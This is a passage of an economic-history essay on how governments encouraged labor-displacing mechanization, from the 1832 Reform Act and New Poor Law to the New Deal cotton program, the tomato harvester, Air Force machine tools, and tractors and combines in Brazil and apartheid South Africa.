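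### Votes for the farmers, workhouses for the laborers

The Act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In the towns it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. In the counties it added tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. That was nearly twice a laborer's yearly earnings at the wage the North Walsham magistrates had recommended. The Act also moved seats from decayed boroughs to the industrial cities and the counties.

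Farm laborers gained nothing directly from the Reform Act. Many of the new county voters were tenant farmers, the class that had bought the threshing machines. If reform was a concession to the threat of revolution, Parliament made it to the rioters' potential allies, such as shopkeepers and manufacturers, and not to the rioters themselves. The Whigs meant to enfranchise only the "respectable" part of society, and the government that carried the Act had also sent the troops and the special commission against the rioters.

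Two years later the reformed Parliament changed the only form of compensation that laborers had. Under the old Poor Law, a parish could give an unemployed man money or bread while he lived at home, and many parishes topped up low wages. Both parties thought the system needed reform. Aidt and Franck note that the royal commission investigating it also examined the causes of the riots, and attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment and the rest to agitators or beer shops. But the commissioners believed that relief was part of the problem, because it let employers pay less and gave laborers less reason to look for work.

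The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, usually called the New Poor Law, grouped parishes into unions under a central commission in London. Each union was to have a workhouse, and the commissioners wanted able-bodied men to get help only by entering it with their families. They meant conditions inside to be worse than those of the poorest laborer with a job, so that only people with no alternative would apply. A man who had lost his winter threshing work to a machine could have to give up his home to get help for a few months. Local ratepayers elected the guardians who ran each union, and in farming districts many guardians were the same farmers who decided whether to hire him in the spring. Many unions went on paying some people at home, partly because it was cheaper than keeping them in a workhouse.

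## American public money for cotton tractors, tomato harvesters and machine tools

English farmers bought their own threshing machines, and the government protected the machines. In the twentieth-century United States, public money helped put labor-displacing machines into use. Federal payments helped cotton landlords buy tractors in the 1930s, a state university developed a tomato harvester, and the Air Force paid for automatic machine tools. Officials may have intended the job losses, foreseen them without wanting them, or ignored them.

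### Paying landlords to leave land idle

Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act in May 1933 to raise farm prices, which had fallen by about a quarter relative to other wholesale prices. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) paid farmers to plant less, so that a smaller crop would sell for more. Much of the South's cotton land was farmed by people who didn't own it. Sharecroppers worked with the landlord's mules and tools, usually for half the crop. Share tenants had some mules or tools of their own and kept more of the crop.

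Under the 1934 contract, landlords left 40 percent of their usual cotton acreage idle, according to Time's *Cotton Cut Canvass*, and about a million signed. For every pound the idle land would normally have grown, the government paid 3.5 cents in rent and 1 cent as a "parity" payment. According to Amberson's *The New Deal for Share-Croppers* (1935), the landlord kept all the rent and half the parity payment, for a total of 4 cents, and the cropper got half a cent.

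Suppose a landlord has ten sharecropping families on 200 acres, and each acre yields 200 pounds. He leaves 80 acres idle and sells the cotton from the other 120 at 12 cents a pound, roughly the price in 1934:

| | Keeps the ten families | Evicts them and hires wage labor |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's government payments | $640 | $720 |
| Landlord's share of the crop | $1,440 | $2,880 |
| Total before wages and a tractor | $2,080 | $3,600 |

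Evicting the families was profitable if wages and the tractor together cost less than $1,520 a year. Labor was cheap. Amberson describes an Arkansas plantation that promised 75 cents for a thirteen-hour day but paid only 35 cents of it.

But only $80 of the $1,520 comes from the government. The rest is the croppers' half of the harvest, which a landlord could have kept for himself in the 1920s too. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, argues that the need for pickers had kept landlords from replacing croppers with tractors. A tractor could plow, but people still picked cotton by hand, and areas far from cities had too few workers to hire at harvest. Landlords offered families a share of the crop to keep them there until the picking was done. With those families on the land all year, a tractor that did their spring work saved the landlord very little.

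The Depression and the AAA removed that obstacle. Landlords grew less cotton, so they needed fewer pickers, and they could hire the unemployed, including tenants they had just evicted. The AAA also gave large owners the capital to buy tractors, as Fligstein (1983) notes in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*.

Attempts to treat tenants more fairly may have led to more evictions. The AAA later raised the tenant's part of the payment until it roughly matched his share of the crop. In the example, the families would then receive $360 instead of $80, and the landlord would gain $280 more by evicting them. Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, thought this might be the main reason most of the decline in tenancy came after 1935.

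The economist Lee Alston argues that the causation ran largely the other way. Tractors were improving quickly, and a landlord with a tractor had fewer workers to supervise, so he had less need to motivate them with a share of the crop. A landlord who wanted more of the AAA money could also simply demand it, since his tenants had no better options.

*The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) compares tractor adoption across counties that received different amounts of federal money. AAA payments, cheap farm loans, and relief and public works all seem to have encouraged farmers to get tractors, but the estimates for the AAA are the least precise. The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 16.8 percent in 1930 to 32.4 percent in 1940, and the AAA was probably only one of several reasons for the increase.

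### How many tenants the program displaced

Landlords were already displacing tenants before the AAA existed. The federal study *Landlord and Tenant on the Cotton Plantation* (Woofter, Blackwell and colleagues, 1936) cites a survey of 825 displaced families in eastern North Carolina. Three fifths had lost their farms between 1929 and 1932, and the number of new cases fell sharply in 1933. The main reason for the displacement was that landlords could no longer afford to advance their tenants food and supplies until harvest.

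On the plantations that Woofter and colleagues studied, the number of families rose by about 8 percent between 1930 and 1935, with wage hands increasing by 19.5 percent and sharecroppers by only 1.4 percent. In the Mississippi Delta, a county farm agent who also grew cotton said he would switch entirely to day labor because "it's the only way a landlord can make money now."

Their study also found that the AAA kept some displaced croppers from returning. The program based each farm's cotton allowance on the acreage planted in the Depression years, when many croppers had already lost their places. Higher cotton prices would normally have brought some of them back, but the allowances kept landlords from planting the land those croppers would have worked. A program can therefore leave people without work even if it causes few evictions.

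According to Myrdal, the number of croppers fell by almost a third between 1930 and 1940. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South*, compared cotton counties that received more AAA money with counties that received less. They concluded that the AAA played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black share tenants who managed their own farming. Fishback (2018), in *The Newest on the New Deal*, reports that where the AAA spent more on cotton, the numbers of Black and white croppers fell by similar amounts, but the number of Black managing tenants fell more than the number of white ones.

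This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the Depression hit the whole Cotton Belt while AAA spending differed from county to county. The program's effects are still hard to separate fully from those of the slump, since counties that depended heavily on cotton both suffered more from the slump and received more AAA money. Fishback also reports higher infant mortality, for both races, in southern counties with more AAA spending. That fits the view that the program made many poor families poorer while raising landowners' incomes.

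### What officials knew and what they enforced

The contract's drafters expected landlords to evict people, so Section 7 required each landlord to keep the normal number of tenants and other employees and to let tenants stay in their houses rent-free through 1935. But the requirement on numbers applied only "in so far as possible," and the landlord had only to "endeavor in good faith" to cut acreage in a way that caused little disturbance.

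In 1934 Calvin Hoover, an investigator for the Agriculture Department, reported that the program gave landlords a motive to reduce the number of tenants and that enforcement was inadequate. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, wrote that he was "fully aware that acreage adjustment produces its unemployment problem," and compared it to shutting factories. The government foresaw job losses and went ahead, though causing them was not its aim. The tractor's part was harder to foresee. According to Whatley, informed observers in the 1920s had not expected large machines to displace tenants until there was a working mechanical cotton picker.

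Depew and colleagues point out that reducing the number of tenants broke the contract, but the AAA's Cotton Section held that a landlord could replace one tenant with another as long as the number stayed the same. Time's *Bootleg Slavery* reported that some landlords' lawyers had correctly told them the contract had "no legal teeth." About 7,000 croppers had written to the AAA to protest.

The department investigated complaints, but often badly. According to Amberson, the inquiry at one 14,000-acre Arkansas plantation took no more than six hours. The investigator didn't look at the books, and he told his guide that he doubted he had heard the truth. He cleared the plantation anyway, and the AAA soon released its check. Holley notes in *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* that tenants had no place on the county committees that ran the program locally.

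Early in 1935 the AAA's legal section, under Jerome Frank, tried to change this by ruling that landlords had to keep the same tenants. The AAA's head, Chester Davis, feared losing southern support in Congress and, with Wallace's consent, dismissed Frank and several colleagues.

### Tenants without votes

Harry Mitchell, a socialist, and Clay East, who ran a gas station, helped found the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in Tyronza, Arkansas, in July 1934, after landowners failed to share their federal AAA payments with sharecroppers. Both Black and white sharecroppers joined. The union backed 23 families who sued a Tyronza planter, Hiram Norcross, to stop him from evicting them, but they lost. In a similar case, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a tenant had no claim to the payments because only the landlord had signed the contract with the government.

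Planters and local officers responded to the union with evictions, arrests and beatings. In March 1935 armed men forced the socialist leader Norman Thomas off a platform at Birdsong, Arkansas. During a strike in 1936, men abducted and whipped two of the union's supporters, the minister Claude Williams and Willie Sue Blagden. Unlike the British government in 1812 and 1830, the federal government sent no troops to put down the protest. It continued its payments to the planters and left them and the sheriffs to deal with the protest.

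Most of the people who suffered couldn't vote against the government. Southern states kept nearly all Black citizens from voting, and poll taxes excluded many poor whites. Whatley notes that this made it politically convenient for President Franklin Roosevelt to avoid offending southern members of Congress, whose support he needed. A Black sharecropper quoted in Macmillan's *The American Promise* said that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords.

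*Black Cotton Farmers and the Agricultural Adjustment Administration* (Lewis 1935) argued that farm politics had always served the farmer as an independent businessman, and so naturally produced a program that raised each farm's income regardless of who received it. Lewis therefore warned against blaming the character of Roosevelt's officials. He also predicted that a mechanical picker would bring "technological unemployment" to the Cotton Belt, which it did after the Second World War. Governments in Brazil and South Africa later subsidized farm machinery while many of the workers it affected had no effective vote.

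Federal relief reached some of the displaced, but it was meager. Woofter and colleagues found that plantation families who received it in 1934 got an average of less than $27 for the year. A federal program also lent destitute farmers money for food, mules and equipment, but it had only one client on the 646 plantations in the study. Planters had little land to spare for the program, and some preferred to let the relief office feed their workers between seasons. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from the national pension system.

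### The tomato harvester

Mechanization was a side effect of price policy in cotton, but it was the goal of tomato research at the University of California's Davis campus. In the 1940s the plant breeder Jack Hanna began looking for a tomato that a machine could pick. It had to be firm, and all the fruit on a plant had to ripen at about the same time. The engineer Coby Lorenzen designed a harvester that cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit, while workers riding on the machine sorted it. A private manufacturer, Blackwelder, was selling the machine by the early 1960s.

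Growers had little reason to buy the tomato harvester as long as they could hire Mexican workers under the Bracero program. From 1942 the program brought in men on temporary contracts, more than 400,000 a year at its peak in the late 1950s. They made up most of the workforce in California's tomato harvest. Labor unions and other critics argued that the program held down Americans' wages, and Congress let it expire at the end of 1964.

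Machines picked less than 5 percent of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 but about 95 percent in 1968. William Friedland and Amy Barton estimated in *Destalking the Wily Tomato* (1975) that the number of harvest workers fell from about 50,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972. The harvester was also too expensive for small farms, so the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade.

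Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, asked whether American farm workers gained when the braceros left. They used archival records to work out how heavily each state had relied on braceros, then compared farm wages and employment before and after the program ended. Pay should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers if growers had no alternative to hand labor, but it need not have risen if growers could change their methods.

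After the bracero program ended in 1964, wages grew no faster in the states that had relied on braceros than in the others, and domestic workers did not gain jobs there. Growers bought machines for crops that had suitable ones, such as tomatoes, and grew less of those that didn't, such as asparagus and strawberries. Some Mexican workers kept coming without papers, which may also have held wages down, but the speed of the change in tomatoes is hard to explain without the harvester.

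The end of the Bracero program also complicates the count of jobs lost. Most people who picked tomatoes in 1964 were braceros, and they had to go home when the program ended, before most growers bought a harvester. Without the machine, growers might have raised wages to attract Americans, pressed for a new guest-worker program, or moved production to Mexico. The harvester removed about 32,000 jobs that somebody might otherwise have filled, but it is misleading to say that it put 32,000 people out of work.

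In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970), Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated that the gross return to society on the money spent developing the tomato harvester was around 1,000 percent. They found that the gains were large enough to compensate the displaced workers for their lost wages and still leave a benefit, but nobody compensated them.

In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid organization, sued the university on behalf of farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farms. The plaintiffs argued that the university had unlawfully spent public money to benefit large agricultural businesses. They also relied on the Hatch Act of 1887, which funds agricultural research for the good of rural life.

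The suit lasted ten years. In 1987 a trial judge ruled that the Hatch Act required the university to give primary consideration to small family farmers, and ordered it to set up a process for doing so. A state appeals court reversed the decision in 1989, so the university never had to change how it chose its research. By then, workers' lost jobs had become a secondary issue, because the judge's order concerned small farmers.

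The controversy had more effect outside the courts. Around the time of the suit, Agriculture Secretary Bob Bergland said his department should not pay for research meant to replace farm workers. Mechanical harvesters had begun replacing tomato pickers about fifteen years earlier.

The university's researchers clearly intended the machine to reduce the number of pickers. Hanna and Lorenzen did not want to put people out of work for its own sake, and they could reasonably expect a labor shortage if the Bracero program ended. But a tomato harvester that needed as many people as before would have been a failure, so reducing the workforce was closer to being a stated aim of their project than of the AAA. Even so, it was a research goal at a public university, not a target in a government plan.

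### Machine tools for the Air Force

A skilled machinist cuts metal by guiding a lathe or milling machine and judging each movement. Under numerical control, the machine follows coded instructions, originally on punched tape, that someone who has never touched the machine can write in an office. In 1949 the Air Force gave a contract to John Parsons, a manufacturer who had proposed such a system for making aircraft parts. He brought in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which soon took over the work and demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

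Few companies wanted to buy numerically controlled machine tools, which were complicated and expensive, so the Air Force created a market by paying to install more than a hundred in its contractors' factories in the mid-1950s. It also helped finance APT, a machine-tool programming language that needed a large computer. The historian David Noble estimated that the Air Force had spent at least $62 million on numerical control by 1959.

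In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argues that automated machine tools came to use numerical control partly because managers and engineers wanted to take control away from machinists. His main evidence is an alternative called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. General Electric and other companies had built working versions by the late 1940s. Record-playback automated repetition but still depended on the machinist's skill, whereas numerical control moved the planning to the office.

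American manufacturers had just been through the major strikes of 1945 and 1946, and Noble quotes managers who welcomed a machine that reduced their dependence on skilled workers. He points out that many ordinary parts didn't need the elaborate system the Air Force had paid for. He argues that a cheaper technology, which suited small shops and skilled machinists, lost out because the people with money had little interest in it.

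The strongest reason to doubt him is that new jets needed wing panels and other parts cut from solid metal to complicated curves, and the Air Force wanted every copy to match. Record-playback could repeat only what a machinist had managed to do once, and a design change could mean making a new recording by hand. With numerical control, an engineer could define a curve mathematically and calculate the tool's path. The Air Force would have had good reason to choose numerical control even if machinists had never gone on strike.

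The Air Force's money went to heavily unionized aircraft plants, but those plants also had the greatest need for complex parts, so we can't tell from this spending whether weakening the unions was a motive. Noble has better evidence of what managers hoped to do with the machines than of why the Air Force paid for them.

Later factory practice partly supports him. Maryellen Kelley (1989), in *Unionization and Job Design under Programmable Automation*, found that machinists in many American plants did write programs, so numerical control did not in itself take that work away from them. But they were less likely to do it in unionized plants, possibly because managers there wanted to keep control from the union, or because union job rules made it harder to combine programming with machining.

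The early numerically controlled machines displaced few people. They made up only about 2 percent of American machine tools in the late 1970s, before cheap microprocessors made the technology practical for ordinary factories. *Automation After the Assembly Line*, by Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith (2022), compared industries by how far their kinds of tools had moved to computer control since the 1970s. Less educated workers lost jobs in the more exposed industries, but college-educated workers gained enough jobs for total employment to rise. Employment gains were strongest in unionized jobs, the opposite of what managers hoping to weaken unions would have wanted.

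The Air Force seems to have given little thought to machinists' jobs when it chose what to fund, though others in government were aware of the concern. Congress held hearings on automation in 1955, while the Air Force was placing its machines, and passed a retraining law in 1962.

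## Mechanization and repression in Brazil and South Africa

Brazil's military government and South Africa's apartheid government both helped farmers buy machines in the 1960s and 1970s, and neither depended on the votes of the people who lost work or land. Both used force against rural opposition. Brazil's generals then offered farm workers pensions, health care and state-supervised unions. South Africa's government moved Black families off white-owned farms and used the police to keep them out of the cities.

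### Cheap loans for Brazilian tractors

Brazil's farm workers were organizing quickly before the army overthrew President João Goulart in 1964. The year before, a strike of 200,000 people had stopped 90 percent of the sugar industry in the northeastern state of Pernambuco, and Goulart had proposed land reform.

Brazil's generals preferred to modernize the big estates. Their Land Statute of November 1964 allowed the government to expropriate land. But according to Helfand's *The Political Economy of Agricultural Policy in Brazil*, the president's message to Congress exempted large landowners who modernized and kept their land productive. Buying tractors could therefore help protect an estate from land reform as well as save on wages.

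Brazil's government set up a national rural credit system in 1965, and from 1973 to 1983 it held interest rates on farm loans well below inflation. Buyers of Brazilian-made machinery could borrow for five years at up to 15 percent, according to *Two Decades of Subsidized Agricultural Credit in Brazil* (de Araujo and Meyer, 1986). In the late 1970s, prices rose by 40 percent a year, and later by nearly 80 percent.

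Suppose a farmer borrows 100,000 cruzeiros for a tractor at 15 percent and repays the loan in five equal yearly installments of 29,832. With inflation at 40 percent, the first installment is worth only 21,308 in the money of the year he bought the tractor, and the last is worth 5,547. The government in effect pays for the rest of the tractor:

| Yearly inflation | Real value of all five installments | Share of the tractor the farmer gets free |
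|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100,000 | None |
| 40% | 60,700 | 39% |
| 80% | 35,300 | 65% |

Brazil's real interest rate on rural credit fell to minus 35 percent in 1979, according to Houtzager's *State and Unions in the Transformation of the Brazilian Countryside, 1964-1979* (1998). Helfand estimates that the credit subsidy averaged 14.7 percent of the value of farm output from 1975 to 1982.

The loans partly made up for other policies that hurt farmers. An overvalued currency and protection for industry lowered the prices of most farm products by around 20 percent in the 1970s. Low prices hurt farmers of every size, but few got the loans. In the 1980 census, almost 80 percent of farms reported no credit from any source. Farms under 10 hectares made up half of all farms and received 5 percent of the credit, while those of 100 to 1,000 hectares made up less than a tenth and received 42 percent.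 Banks preferred large borrowers because they had secure land titles and collateral and were cheaper to serve.

Tax relief favored the same people. Binswanger (1991) explains in *Brazilian Policies that Encourage Deforestation in the Amazon* that a landowner could deduct two to six times the full cost of a machine from farm income in the first year. If the multiple was three, a tractor that cost 100,000 cruzeiros canceled the tax on 300,000 cruzeiros of farm profits, as long as deductions did not exceed 80 percent of total farm profits. Smallholders gained nothing because they were too poor to owe income tax.

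Brazilian factories made 6,300 tractors in 1967 and over 70,000 in 1976. De Araujo and Meyer cite two studies in which the amount of tractor financing explained demand better than the price of tractors relative to farm wages did. These findings are weaker evidence for the effect of credit than they seem, because some farmers who took cheap loans would have bought a tractor with their own money. Still, it would be surprising if a subsidy of a third or more of the price had little effect.

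### Crushing the rural movements, then building unions

After the coup, the army and private landowners attacked the rural movements so thoroughly that only unions with ties to the more moderate and conservative parts of the Catholic Church survived. The government changed its approach in 1968, when 5,000 sugarcane workers went on strike in Cabo, a district of Pernambuco. The labor minister flew in and acknowledged that the workers' demands were legitimate. He offered them social benefits through their unions and threatened severe repression if they did not go back to work.

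In 1971, while the army was fighting a small guerrilla force in the Amazon region, the government extended the Cabo arrangement to the whole country through a program called PRORURAL. The program paid retirement and disability pensions, helped with funeral costs, and provided medical and dental care. The pensions were only half the minimum wage, but rural workers had never had any before, and they paid nothing into the program directly. A 2 percent tax on farm products and a 2.4 percent payroll tax on urban companies funded it. By December 1973, nearly a million rural workers were drawing retirement pensions.

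Workers did not have to lose a job to a machine to qualify for PRORURAL, so it wasn't strictly compensation for displacement. According to Houtzager, the generals wanted to deprive communists of supporters, keep people from leaving the countryside, and weaken the landowning families who ran local politics. A worker who got his pension through a union and could take his employer to a labor court depended less on the landowner.

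The agency in charge could not deliver services itself, so it hired unions, local governments, employers' associations and charities to deliver them. CONTAG, the national confederation of rural workers' unions, had little choice but to accept, because if its unions refused the contracts, the money would go to the local politicians and employers they were trying to escape. CONTAG tried to use the money to build a movement. It ran courses on workers' legal rights and constantly called for land reform. Because of the Land Statute, it could present this as a demand that the government obey its own law.

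Union membership grew from about one million in 1971 to over six million in 1978, though probably fewer than half paid dues. In 1979, delegates from 2,275 unions voted for strikes and immediate land reform. About 20,000 sugarcane workers in the Northeast then went on strike, and 240,000 rural workers followed in 1980.

The generals may not have created their own opposition, since the strike of 1980 was only slightly larger than the one in Pernambuco in 1963, before the coup. Houtzager estimates that about two thirds of the unions in 1979 did little except deliver services or hand out favors. Many members thought a union was there to pull teeth, provide medicine and fill in forms. These unions kept the movement from becoming more militant in the 1980s, and it won few victories after the first sugar strikes.

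Tractors also hadn't replaced the strikers. Northeastern planters had largely ignored the government's offers to help them modernize and still needed many workers in the cane fields. Those workers could hurt their employers by staying home, which people who had already lost their jobs to machines couldn't do.

### What tractors did and what land policy did

The rural share of Brazil's population fell from 55 percent in 1960 to less than 29 percent in 1985. São Paulo grew from 3.6 million people to 9 million, and the number living in its shantytowns rose from about 30,000 to 629,000. Brazil's economy also grew by 11.2 percent a year between 1967 and 1973, so many people would have had good reason to move to a city even if tractors had not replaced them.

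Labor law also drove people off the estates. A 1963 law gave rural workers a minimum wage, paid vacations and compensation for dismissal. Once unions began taking claims under it to court, landowners in the northeastern sugar region, São Paulo and Minas Gerais expelled the workers who lived on their land and hired temporary labor instead. Researchers largely agree that the threat of enforcement contributed to the expulsions, as did machines and high prices for crops suited to mechanization. A family expelled because of the law could end up doing the same work for the same landowner by the day, much as some evicted sharecroppers did in the American South.

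Land policy hurt smallholders even where farms did not mechanize. Binswanger explains that when a poor family borrows to buy land at a price equal to the value of the land's future profits, those profits go to the lender and the family keeps only what it could have earned as wages. If tax breaks and cheap credit draw rich investors to land, the price rises above that level, and a family that buys has to live on less than a laborer's wage. Many poor people therefore moved to the Amazon frontier to look for unclaimed land.

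In *Políticas trabalhista, fundiária e de crédito agrícola*, the economist de Rezende blames a combination of labor, land and credit policy. He argues that regulation made it impractical to hire temporary workers and run family farms, while cheap credit encouraged landowners to replace them with machines. He recommends deregulating Brazil's farm labor and land markets and sharply reducing the credit subsidy. His account fits the expulsions, but many landowners responded to the law by hiring more temporary workers, so the law can't have made hiring them impractical everywhere.

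*Cultivating Progress* (2026) draws on Hayami and Ruttan's theory that farmers adopt labor-saving machines most where workers are scarce. Almost two thirds of Brazil's machinery loans went to three southern and southeastern states, which had over 70 percent of the tractors. These were also among the most commercial farming regions, with growing cities nearby. Either credit or competition for workers could explain the many tractors there, so the timing and location of purchases don't show which mattered more.

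Tractors did not eliminate small farms either. The number of farms under 10 hectares rose slightly during the 1970s, from 2.52 million to 2.60 million, but their share of farm output fell from 17.8 to 13 percent. Cheap credit helped large farms increase their share, while many smallholders stayed on the land but became relatively poorer.

### The landless movement

In 1984, activists founded the Landless Workers' Movement (MST), which organized poor families to occupy large estates and demand title to them. The next year, the military handed power to a civilian government, which promised land to 1.4 million families by 1989 but settled fewer than a tenth of them.

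Landowners had also organized. They formed the UDR to fight land reform, and a broader coalition of farm organizations lobbied the assembly that wrote the 1988 constitution, which exempted "productive land" from expropriation for land reform. An owner who had used cheap loans to mechanize an idle estate was therefore about as safe from expropriation under democracy as under military rule. Rural workers did better on welfare than on land reform, since the constitution doubled their minimum pension to the full minimum wage and gave women the same benefits as men.

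The MST wanted land, not a ban on tractors. The cheap loans ended because the government could no longer afford the subsidy, not because of protest. Inflation passed 100 percent in 1980, and foreign lenders stopped lending soon afterward. Democratic governments kept helping farmers buy machines. Machinery, equipment and vehicles accounted for 53 percent of rural investment credit in the 2020/21 farming year, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Rural Investment BNDES Credit Contributes to Agricultural Intensification*.

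### White farms and Black labor in South Africa

South Africa's government had already favored white farmers for decades when the National Party came to power in 1948 and introduced apartheid, its system of racial separation and white rule. Laws passed in 1913 and 1936 reserved nearly all farmland for white people and confined Black landholding to "native reserves", which the government later called homelands. White farmers got cheap credit, subsidies and protection from imports. According to Williams's *Capitalism and Agriculture*, taxes and exports from the gold mines made it possible to subsidize grain farming.

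Many Black families on white farms were labor tenants. The family lived on the farm, grew crops and kept cattle there, and in return some of its members worked for the owner for part of the year. White farmers' associations wanted full-time wage workers instead. The government began banning labor tenancy district by district in 1964 and abolished it nationwide in 1981. Human Rights Watch's *History of Land Expropriation in South Africa* estimates that perhaps a million people had lived on farms as labor tenants in 1936. In 1973 the government counted only 16,000 remaining contracts. (One contract covered a whole family, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

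A farmer could evict a family by giving it a letter, called a *trekpas*, with a date by which it had to leave with its animals, usually within a month. If the family stayed, he reported it to the police for trespassing or illegal squatting. He didn't have to give a reason, find the family another place to live, or pay for the house it had built, even if the family had lived there for decades.

Pass laws then limited where the family could go. Every Black person over 16 had to carry an identity document, and anyone whose document had a "farmworker only" stamp could hardly ever get other legal work. Between 1960 and 1980, the share of Black South Africans living in urban areas fell from 29.6 to 26.7 percent, while the share living in the reserves rose from under 40 to nearly 53 percent. In Brazil, by contrast, people who lost their place on a farm could move to São Paulo.

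### Combine harvesters in the Western Transvaal

The best evidence on how machines affected farm employment comes from the economist Mike de Klerk's *Seasons That Will Never Return* (1984), which reports a survey of 61 maize farms in six districts of the Western Transvaal, covering 1968 to 1981. In 1968, most farmers still hired teams of about 50 people to pick the maize by hand.

| | 1968 | 1981 |
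|---|---|---|
| Maize area harvested by combine | 25–30% | about 95% |
| Cropland sprayed with weedkiller | 15% | about 95% |
| Seasonal harvest jobs per 1,000 hectares for people living elsewhere | about 100 | under 20 |
| Seasonal harvest jobs per 1,000 hectares for families living on white farms | 10 | 16 |
| Seasonal workers harvesting or weeding in the six districts | about 105,000 | 40,000–45,000 |

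Seasonal harvest jobs per 1,000 hectares fell by almost 70 percent, and because the area under maize hardly changed, the region's total fell by about as much. De Klerk attributes 37 percent of the fall in seasonal employment to mechanical harvesting, 32 percent to weedkillers, and 24 percent to better-organized hand harvesting, in which farmers kept the threshing machine in one place instead of moving it from field to field.

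The remaining work was lighter, mostly picking up what the combine had missed. Farmers gave much of it to the wives and children of their permanent workers, who could be paid less and had little power to refuse because they lived on the farm. Most of the people who lost seasonal jobs were women from the reserves, chiefly Bophuthatswana. De Klerk's earlier thesis on the same survey, *Technological change and employment in South African agriculture* (1983), found that few men seem to have become unemployed, but that these women generally couldn't find other jobs. The men benefited from a boom in mining, manufacturing and construction in the early 1970s. The women's main alternatives were informal work and domestic service, where jobs were not increasing.

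De Klerk did not find that government support was a major cause. Combines were cheaper than hand harvesting on farms that produced more than 250 tonnes of maize, and about nine in ten farms already did in 1968. Yet farmers bought most of their combines between 1973 and 1977, when farms were growing rapidly and mines and factories were competing for male workers. A new tax rule let farmers deduct the full cost of a machine in the year they bought it, but it took effect in 1977, after most had mechanized, and few said it had influenced them.

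This timing is good evidence against the tax rule but not against state support in general. De Klerk notes that policy had long made it cheaper for farmers to replace workers with machines, and that real interest rates fell below zero in the mid-1970s, just as farmers were buying combines and land. He ties the low rates to inflation and only loosely to policy, but the state ran a Land Bank for farmers and could have raised the bank's rates. He also relied on farmers' own accounts of their motives, and they may have preferred to talk about unreliable workers rather than public money. The support probably made farmers more willing to mechanize, while the growth of farms and the competition for men explain when they did.

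### How much of the removals machines can explain

Human Rights Watch estimates that the South African government forcibly removed at least 3.5 million people from their homes and land, most of them in the 1960s and 1970s. About 1,129,000 of them had lived on white-owned farms. Even if mechanization caused all of the farm removals, it would account for only about a third of the total. Officials also expelled people from city neighborhoods and from Black-owned land in areas they had declared white, and those removals had little to do with farm machinery.

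Machines don't fully explain that third either. White farmers and the government had been trying to end independent Black farming on white land since at least 1913, long before farms had combines or even many tractors. But tractors did make tenants easier to do without. They replaced the tenants' oxen, and farmers plowed up land where tenants had grazed their cattle. Budlender (1984), in *Agriculture and Technology*, quotes a former tenant on the people who had to go: "They were rendered redundant because the machines had taken over." Another recalled a farmer calling everyone together to announce that tractors were coming, sharecropping was over, and people would have to sell their cattle.

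Combine harvesters had a weaker connection to the removals. In the Western Transvaal, labor tenancy had practically disappeared by the 1960s, before most farmers bought combines, and researchers recorded only a few removals of families from white farms there. Most of the women who lost harvest work already lived in the reserves, so no one had to evict them. Elsewhere, tenants lost their homes because the government had banned their contracts. De Klerk suggests that where mechanization pushed permanent workers and their families off the farms, it served the relocation program, perhaps unintentionally.

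The South African government set out to reduce the number of Black people living on white farms, and its officials could limit how many tenants each farmer kept. This did not amount to a stated aim of employing fewer paid workers. The government wanted Black labor, but not Black residents who had a claim to the land. Farmers constantly complained of labor shortages, and in the late 1950s the government was hiring out about 200,000 convicts a year to them.

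### Tenure law after 1994

After South Africa's first election open to all races, in 1994, the new government passed laws about land and housing rather than farm jobs. The Restitution of Land Rights Act of 1994 let people claim land that they or their families had lost under racial laws since 1913, or ask for compensation. The Labour Tenants Act of 1996 protected people who worked in exchange for the use of farmland and whose parents or grandparents had done the same. Owners could evict these tenants only for specified reasons and with an order from the Land Claims Court, and the tenants could apply to own the land they used. The Extension of Security of Tenure Act of 1997 covered other people living on farms and made it a crime to evict them without a court order.

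These laws came too late for most of the people whom apartheid governments had removed, and they did little for seasonal workers, such as women from Bophuthatswana, who had lost jobs on farms where they had never lived. They also depended on the Department of Land Affairs, which received only 0.4 percent of the national budget. By the deadline at the end of 1998, people had filed 63,455 restitution claims. By May 2001 the authorities had settled 12,150, mostly by paying cash to people who had lost property in cities. The Land Claims Court reviewed evictions that magistrates had approved and reportedly overturned perhaps more than half of those that reached it, but some families had already left by the time their files arrived.

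In 2001 a committee of labor tenants in Mpumalanga province threatened to invade farms, and people whose families the apartheid government had removed occupied a farm in the Northern Cape. The democratic government that followed apartheid used the law to defend farms, ordering the occupiers off.

### Organization and dispersal

Mechanization did little political damage to either government while it was in power. Brazil's generals faced large rural strikes only in their last years, and a debt crisis hurt them more. In South Africa, the opposition that forced the government to negotiate was strongest in the townships and urban unions.

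But the two policies left displaced people in very different positions. Brazilian rural workers had union offices in thousands of small towns, a national confederation and some experience of using the courts, and they kept these after military rule ended. South Africa's displaced tenants and seasonal workers had no comparable organization. Many had ended up in crowded settlements with little land and no common employer. Farm workers had no basic legal protection of their working hours until 1993. When land reform came, most of the rural poor had to make claims as individuals or scattered communities.

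Other differences between the two countries could also explain this. Brazil had Catholic and communist organizers with long experience in the countryside, and its government did not exclude people from citizenship by race. Chile is a closer comparison. Its rural workers had mobilized even more intensely before the 1973 coup, and according to Houtzager their unions never recovered from the repression that followed. Brazil's generals repressed the country's rural movement just as deliberately, but then paid a new one to deliver health care and pensions. That probably explains much of why the new movement survived, and also why so many of its unions were reluctant to fight.

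## Retraining, severance pay and bargained automation in democracies

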